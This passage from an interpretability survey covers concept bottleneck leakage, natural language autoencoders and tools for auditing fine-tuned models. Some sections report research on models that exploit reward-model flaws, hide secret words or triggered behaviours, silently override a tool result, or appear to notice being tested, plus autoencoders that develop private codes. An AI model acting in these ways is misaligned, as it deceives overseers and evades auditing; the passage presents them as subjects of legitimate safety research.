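In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model's bottleneck included only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance as AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counting half. Given only the true values of two concepts, a quarter of these pairs are tied, so the best possible AUC is 1 − 0.25 / 2 = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the missing one.

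Similar results occur with real photos. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) trained a joint model to identify bird species, with λ set to 0.01. It named the species correctly for 82.1% of the photos but got the full list of concepts right for only 0.1%.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to f. The rounded scores are called hard concepts. In the crow example, both scores become 1, so the model can only guess, as it should. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50% with hard ones.

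In Havasi and colleagues' tests on bird photos, hard concepts lowered accuracy to 79.5%, from 82.7% for the best soft model. They recovered most of this loss by predicting the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. A model that has already predicted "fur", for example, can rule out "scales". This brought accuracy to 81.7% and raised the share of photos with every concept right from 68% to 81%, but by their timings the model took about five times as long to train as a soft model.

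Rounding doesn't stop all leakage, because ten yes-or-no concepts can still form 1,024 patterns, more than enough for a model to use as a code. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

A side channel gives f some unnamed information as well, to make up for what the named concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues feared that information about a named concept would also pass through the channel, so that correcting the concept's score would change only part of what f receives about it. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) says that side channels do sacrifice both interpretability and correction. Havasi and colleagues, however, found corrections nearly as effective with a side channel as without one. Their channel carried only yes-or-no values,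 and the user could switch it off, with some loss of accuracy, when the named concepts had to explain everything.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers. A person sees one score per concept, while the final predictor f uses the lists. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these models as an attempt to ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They are accurate and respond well to corrections, but the lists can hold much information that the scores don't show.

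### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much the scores leave out. They trained a simple classifier on an embedding model's displayed scores alone to name the species in CUB, the collection of bird photos that most of this research uses. The classifier was right for 69.7% of the photos and the model itself for 76.9%. The difference comes from information that the model uses but doesn't display. With the original labels for individual photos instead of the majority votes, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%.

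The displayed scores themselves contain information beyond their named concepts. Classifiers that received the true concept labels for each photo identified only about 37% of the birds correctly. The labels are noisy, so this isn't a strict limit, but it is far below the 70% or more usually reported for bottleneck models. Part of the gap comes from majority voting, which gives every photo of a species the same list of concepts. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict the whole list, including the colour of legs hidden in the grass.

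To find out where the extra information enters, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photo each concept score could depend on. When the scores could use the whole photo, a simple classifier could name 72% of the species from them. This fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Small patches also made the concept scores less accurate, so reduced leakage explains only part of the drop.

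Even with local patches, a concept's score didn't always come from the right part of the bird. With majority-vote labels, the model often judged body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which identifies the species well. The strongest evidence was near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. With labels for individual photos, it was near the correct part 59% of the time for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

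The researchers also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. On average, this lowered the embedding model's score for the concept by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, with almost nothing in the scores to explain why.

### Whether leakage is always bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are almost never complete. Its main example uses only 22 of the bird concepts. A leak-free model named 47.6% of the species correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed neurons in its bottleneck reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the leak-free model's.

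Correcting a concept usually has little effect on the answer of a model with so many unnamed neurons. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a loss that penalises wrong answers when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. This favours using the concepts for whatever they can predict and the other neurons for the rest. With the extra loss, an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the leak-free model, compared with 2.0 without it.

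This is good evidence that leakage and correction are compatible, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. The paper argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that the leak-free model is far less accurate. That is a fair point for a birdwatcher, but a firm with a legal duty to explain a refusal, as in the Austrian credit case, would also have to account for the 500 unnamed neurons.

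### Concepts proposed by machines

Labelling concepts by hand is slow. The bird collection has 11,788 photos with 312 attributes to label in each, which makes about 3.7 million judgements. Later methods have a language model propose the concepts. They then label the images using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. In *Language in a Bottle* (2022), GPT-3 wrote 500 candidate sentences per class for about $0.20.

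*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that GPT-3's proposed concepts vary from run to run and may omit some that an expert would include. It also notes that the method works best on the kinds of images that CLIP handles well. For medical images that already have concept labels, the paper recommends the original approach.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order by first finding directions with a sparse autoencoder, then naming them and training a linear classifier on them. On four image collections, it was almost always more accurate than earlier label-free methods, although its concepts weren't chosen for those tasks. However, Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests.

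Machine-generated labels don't prevent leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that accurate concepts can still leak. In its example, a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which the model uses to recognise men.

### Bottlenecks in language models

An early concept bottleneck model for text used GPT-4 to score the concepts in every passage, which was so slow that its developers tested it on only 250 passages per dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) builds a layer of concept neurons into the language model itself, so the model can classify large collections of text and also write text.

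The company Guide Labs has taken this much further with *Steerling-8B* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. An automated system extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into the model's list of over 33,000 concepts.

Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual. Each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. For example, the logit for "insulin" might be 3, with 1.5 from "diabetes", 0.5 from "medication", 0.7 from unknown concepts and 0.3 from the residual. Doubling the contribution from "diabetes" would raise the logit to 4.5, with no retraining.

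According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The performance gap between the two was small and didn't grow with computing power. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

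These results are the best evidence so far that a capable language model can have a concept layer with little loss in performance. But Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates what the layer does in claiming that it forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Predictions can also use information from the unknown concepts and the residual, and nobody has named what that information represents.

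A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The logit is an exact sum of contributions, so removing a concept's contribution must change it, which largely answers the objection for the last step. But the part labelled "diabetes" may still carry information about other things, which is the crow-and-raven problem again.

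### Building it in or explaining it afterwards

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that researchers who study ordinary models may be looking for concepts that were never there. Koh and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained linear probes to find bird concepts in an ordinary network. The probes were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe wouldn't have shown them how to change one concept in the network without changing others.

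But a bottleneck only helps people understand the model that contains it. If a hospital already uses an ordinary network and trains a second model with a bottleneck, what it learns about the second may not be true of the first. Bottlenecks also don't remove the need for explanations afterwards. Saralajew and colleagues had to use probing and blurring to understand models that were designed to be readable, just as they would have with ordinary ones.

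Some designs combine the two approaches. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues place sparse autoencoders inside an image network, so that the network computes with the features they find. The other layers are designed to act as a weighted sum for any given input. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from pixels. In one photo, a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". People can thus see how the network computes concepts from pixels, which ordinary bottlenecks leave opaque, at least for one image at a time, but they must again work out what each concept means. Other researchers train bottlenecks to decode the activations of a separate, ordinary model.

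The case for building concepts into a model is strongest where experts already use an agreed list to decide, as radiologists do with arthritic knees. The list is then nearly complete, so leaking extra information through the concept scores would improve predictions little, and the labels describe the individual x-ray. Bird species and open-ended text lack such a list, so the names of their concept scores need as much testing as the names people give to features in ordinary models.

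## Written summaries of activations and weight changes

The names for concept scores, neurons and directions are usually a few words long. A language model can instead write several sentences about what a network is doing, which tells the reader more but leaves more room for error. Researchers first used language models to describe single neurons, then whole activations, and more recently the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights.

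### One neuron at a time

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. As the explainer, GPT-4 was given the texts that activated a neuron most, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. As the simulator, it was given only the description and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

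Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "rent is due Monday" are 0, 0, 10 and 6. Given the description "deadlines", a simulator predicts 0, 2, 8 and 6, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the actual activations. Given "days of the week", it predicts 0, 0, 2 and 10, and the correlation is 0.46. Doubling every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, because correlation measures how well the patterns match regardless of their overall size.

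Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this method cheaper and more accurate in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They had a model write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a description about technical information scored 0.01, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. They also trained a small model to replace the simulator and another model to write descriptions like the highest-scoring ones. Describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama's MLP layers cost roughly $21,000, or about $0.046 per neuron.

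On a sample of neurons, these machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because Choi and colleagues used this kind of score to choose its descriptions, while the people wrote theirs without such scores.

A high score also reflects only part of what a neuron does. Choi and colleagues tested each description on the 20 texts that activated the neuron most and five random ones, and they note that the behaviour a researcher wants to understand sometimes depends on lower activations. Bills and colleagues warned that a description can score well by capturing something that merely tends to occur with what the neuron does. Some later studies, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, replaced the simulator with an easier test, in which a model uses the description to tell which texts activate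 the neuron.

Even with a good description of every neuron, a reader would still have to work out what the neurons active on a token represent together. Later methods describe the whole activation at once.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activation as part of its input and answers questions about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Karvonen and colleagues, who built on earlier models of this kind, introduced the name in December 2025. Training requires activations paired with questions whose answers researchers already know. In one example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, and the oracle gets an activation from the conversation and must answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

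Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers. When asked about a model's answer to a request to bypass electronic locks, one instead described how memorable a brand name was. Both problems may be worse than usual here because the researchers used a minimal training recipe with a single narrow set of questions.

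A question can also suggest its own answer. When asked whether a model inferred that the user speaks Russian, an oracle might guess "yes" without finding anything about Russian in the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper is mainly about the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no questions or known answers. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

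The researchers run a text through the model under study and record the residual stream at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They then give the verbaliser a fixed prompt to describe this activation, which replaces one token's embedding in the prompt. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages, and the reconstructor receives only these. The reconstructor contains the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a learned conversion from its own activation at the last token to a reconstruction of the original.

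Training reduces the error

average of |h − ĥ|²,

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, both scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an error of 0.6 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.75 of the variance.

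An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, for which they cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next words. One text about Korean history stops at "the Annals of the Jos", and its summary includes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser then learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the NLA typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

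The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions. For example, if four descriptions led to reconstruction errors of 0.12, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.18, training would make the first more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the original activation from each description. After this stage, the NLAs for three Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, the stage raised this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors.

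The reconstruction error would be just as low if the text were a code that only the reconstructor could decode. In some early runs without a warm start, the text turned into gibberish while the variance explained went up. The warm start makes the text readable initially, and a penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps keep it readable. To check for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

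### Russian replies to English prompts

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this, because the NLA's descriptions already referred to Russian at earlier tokens, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian.

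Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the reply began and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. They searched the data and found such examples.

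This is a good result because the faulty examples exist whether or not anyone trusts the NLA. They support the general idea that the model was guessing at the user's native language, but they don't support every sentence in the descriptions. It is also hard to think of a question that would have led researchers to the same discovery with an activation oracle unless they had already suspected it.

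### Editing a description

Researchers can also use a description to change the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's activation at the line break.

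When they added enough of it, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the difference may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model that even numbers earned a reward, then asked it for an odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. They edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting change in activation made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through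 Anthropic's public service.

### Identifying an activation without describing it truly

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For the carrot poem, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A reader can catch this error by looking at the text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasons that way.

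Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training cannot directly prevent such errors. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that identifies it, whether or not the description explains what the activation does in the model. A description can therefore score very well while giving a false account of the model's behaviour.

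For example, in the phone company's network, the residual stream ends up at (3, 4) for the applicant with an income of 3 and two moves. Suppose a verbaliser writes, "She earns 3,000 euros and has moved twice, and the network is refusing her because she is young." A reconstructor that has learned how the network works can get (3, 4) from the first half of the sentence, so the error is zero. The second half is false, since the network never receives her age. The error would still be zero if the verbaliser gave the true reason or no reason.

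Šekrst and Geld call the first half of such a sentence identifying and the second half characterising. In a real NLA, the characterising half may also affect the reconstruction, but it is rewarded for moving the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not it is true. The edited descriptions have a similar limitation. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" affected the model's answers, so the words pick out something that influences behaviour. The experiment doesn't show whether this is a belief about rewards, as the description suggests, or something else, such as a memory of the instructions.

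The NLA's developers accept much of this. They say nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or even readable, and they supported their main findings with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object more to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Policymakers and journalists are more likely to read the announcement than the technical paper.

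### How much a false claim costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, which suggests that the loss rewards truth to some extent. But the pattern was noisy, and removing a false claim related to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more mainly because they tend to be closest.

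*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) measures how much one false claim in a description affects the rebuilt activation. The experiment used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whose rebuilt activations are normally about 22 degrees from the originals. A second language model changed one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and left the rest alone. This increased the angle by 0.06 degrees on average. Using a description of an activation from a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much as the false claim did.

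The false claim adds so little error partly because changing one token moves the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. Similarly, someone 22 metres from a target who steps 1.6 metres sideways ends up √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 metres away.

Denamganaï also counted how often the original description gave a better reconstruction than a replacement. It did so in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with descriptions that differed from it in one claim. The 95% interval for the second figure is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

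The experiment assumes that the NLA's original descriptions are true, which is doubtful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from Anthropic's published NLA for the same Qwen model and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the assertions. If "trademark" was already wrong, changing it to "copyright" replaces one error with another, so there is no true version for any method to prefer. The 60.2% figure may therefore understate the reconstructor's sensitivity to truth.

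In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a published NLA for a Qwen2.5-7B model. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto also found that simple classifiers could recover the general subject of a text from the activation much better than its specific facts. Many of the details that the NLA gets wrong may therefore be missing from the activation.

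For a cleaner test, Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording helped the reconstruction. The same wording was little help to a separately trained reconstructor. Denamganaï looked for private codes in the Qwen NLA but found that its reconstructor worked nearly as well from another model's paraphrases as from the original descriptions. So far there is little sign of private codes in the larger NLAs.

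### Looking for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across the descriptions of several tokens, and treating any findings as hypotheses to test. When they compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. General claims were also more accurate than specific ones. For example, an NLA's description might be right that a text is about Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentions.

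In one example of how this is supposed to work, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced the influence of sparse autoencoder features on the output and found that the earlier answer had influenced it more than the tool's result had.

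Šekrst and Geld point out that such a check is often missing where auditors need it most. NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, but nobody can directly verify whether it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic and also steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the NLA's measure moved in the expected direction or stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the descriptions track some real difference. But a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way as a belief about being tested, so the exact wording of the descriptions remains unconfirmed.

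### A different reward

Lek and colleagues changed the training method in September 2026. They first repeated the standard method on three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The two groups studied different models and counted errors differently, so both findings may be right.

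The standard loss doesn't reward some useful descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor has to guess one of these points. The description "horizontal" rules out the last two. If the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the description, the average error is also 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for providing it.

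Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy lies somewhere between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as (1, 0), so the verbaliser gets a reward for using it. The table compares the two methods in Lek and colleagues' own training runs.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted assertions, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy in classifying the text from its description, standard NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
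|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported assertions with little loss of useful information, although most of its assertions still lacked support. These percentages probably overstate how many assertions about the model are false, because a language model judged each one against the source text alone. A correct statement that Claude was about to rhyme with "rabbit" could therefore count as unsupported. But Flow-NLA doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, since its reward still depends on recovering the activation. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee a true account of how the model works.

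Dingeto's solution is to change the training of the model under study, using small added classifiers to reward it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On the artificial texts, new NLAs then reported these facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, they were right only 44 to 46% of the time, though far more often than without the change. An auditor can also read the facts directly with a simple classifier and check the NLA's reports against the result. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and an already trained model, such as Pythia-160M, needs further training first.

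### Whether the descriptions help in an audit

An NLA could still be useful to auditors even if many of its statements are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a model from an earlier auditing study, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The flaws led to odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI agent had to find the motive behind them. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

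*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) describes a wider set of audit tests using Qwen3-8B. In one set, Qwen had to identify a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that the model had but couldn't readily report.

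Another of their tests comes closer to checking a characterising claim. Qwen was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced the original answer. A second model was then asked to judge from the NLA's description whether the mark had influenced the answer. The second model's scores improved early in the NLA's training but then levelled off, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method raised them much.

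Karvonen and colleagues tested if NLAs and several similar tools help predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools did not improve predictions beyond what the conversation itself showed. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Longer training can also make an NLA less useful. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. One would expect this if the loss only partly reflects what an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing got better results by giving the verbaliser activations from many layers and from earlier tokens. Adding a short final stage that rewarded true claims about the text and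 penalised false ones made the claims considerably more accurate, but using these rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague.

### A model that describes its own fine-tuning

All of these methods start from the activations for a particular input. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method meant to describe a change in the weights themselves. It applies to a model fine-tuned from a known original.

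They first make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known difference from the original. For example, they might fine-tune one version on answers that keep mentioning Harry Potter. Then they train a single adapter, a set of additional weights that can be added to any of these versions. With the adapter in place, the version trained on Harry Potter should answer "Harry Potter" when asked what topic it was trained on. Training adjusts only the adapter, to reduce

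average of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the question about version i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and P is the probability that version i gives to this answer with the adapter added. The researchers then add the adapter to fine-tuned versions that it has never been trained on.

Because the correct answers are known, the loss directly rewards true descriptions, unlike an NLA's loss. But this requires creating thousands of fine-tuned models with known differences, and these models may not resemble the ones auditors care about.

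In the first test, each of 4,760 versions brought up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. One version, for example, compared language models to basketball stars after the right code and answered normally after a wrong one. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100 without giving it the codes. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did almost as well when the secret signal was an invisible character that had not appeared in its training.

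The second test used 8,860 versions, each fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about a single event. The adapter had to produce the headline the stories were based on, which never appeared in them. It scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.00 for asking each fine-tuned model directly.

The adapters didn't transfer between these tasks. For Qwen3-4B, the one trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained the method to report the secret codes instead of the topics, it found none of the 100 codes in any of the five models they tried. They suggest that producing a hidden behaviour is easier than finding what triggers it, just as it can be easier to see what a program might print than to find the password that makes it do so. An auditor could therefore learn that a model has a hidden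 behaviour involving basketball without learning what triggers it.

Goel and colleagues also don't know how the adapter produces its answers. It becomes part of the fine-tuned model rather than receiving the changed weights as a list of numbers, so it may rely on the weights' effects on the model's activations. In that case, the method is closer to an activation oracle than its name suggests.

### Describing the difference between two models

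In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) run the same prompt through the original and fine-tuned models and subtract the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's. They don't read the weights either. If the original gives (2, 1) and the fine-tuned model gives (2, 4), the verbaliser receives the difference, (0, 3), and describes it.

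The verbaliser was trained on ordinary activations, so the researchers first checked whether it could describe sums and differences of them. They used word analogies such as "king − man + woman = queen". When they combined the activations for the three given words, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word.

A further test used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. For most of the fine-tuned models, at least one description of the difference from the original named the word. The most useful tokens came before the user's message, where the activations are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor doesn't have to guess which prompt will bring out the secret.

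Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the verbaliser further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. For seven Qwen models they had kept out of training, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. The descriptions rarely named the other models' words, so the verbaliser hadn't simply learned to list likely secrets. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

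The researchers also tested broad changes in behaviour, which are much harder to check than a single secret word. They used three Qwen models that had become generally misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An AI agent used descriptions of the differences to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and its answers were graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that needs no training of its own. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog post giving practical tips, and the agent tended to mistake these recurring labels for the effect of the fine-tuning.

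## How understanding is measured

AI agents and language models did most of the judging in the tests of written summaries. Whether explanations help people understand a model is a separate question, and researchers use "understand" in at least four senses. People may like an explanation and feel that it makes the model clear. They may recognise the concept it names well enough to pick out inputs that show it. They may be able to predict what the model will do. Or they may do a task, such as finding a fault in the model, better with the explanation than without it.

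People may prefer an explanation that makes them worse at predicting the model. Suppose the phone company tells some applicants the true rule, which compares house moves with three-fifths of income, and tells others, falsely, that income and moves count equally. The first group finds the fraction odd and rates the explanation 3 out of 7 for clarity, while the second group rates theirs 6. But the first group predicts the model's decisions with 100% accuracy, and the second with 84%.

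User ratings can be a misleading measure of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that people's sense of understanding a model often doesn't match how well they do when tested. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Predicting a system's decisions doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some participants predicted the decisions accurately but named the wrong pattern when asked what the system used. Similarly, a doctor may make better diagnoses with a model's explanations only because they persuade her to defer to a model that is more accurate than she is.

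### Who takes the test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded test, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. An important comparison is how well people do with explanations written by other people. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. These tests are cheaper and easier to control. A functionally grounded test uses a formal measure instead of people, such as how few parts an explanation has.

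The concept bottleneck model for knee x-rays could be tested in all three ways. Radiologists could grade knees with and without its concept scores. Lay people could predict the model's grade from the ten scores. Or a program could correct the scores and measure the remaining error, as the model's developers did.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure. Such tests may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues found 362 publications with measures of this kind and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

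Tests with people can't replace all of these measures, because people are poor judges of faithfulness. If a heat map highlights the branch behind a bird instead of the bird, a viewer can't tell whether the model relied on the branch or the map is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues consider tests with people the gold standard for measuring whether explanations help them, but want researchers to measure faithfulness separately.

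### Predicting the model's output

There are two common ways to test simulatability, or how well someone can predict what the model will do. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. An applicant to the phone company who knows the three-fifths rule should predict that someone with an income of 4 and two moves will get a contract, since three-fifths of 4 is 2.4, which is more than 2.

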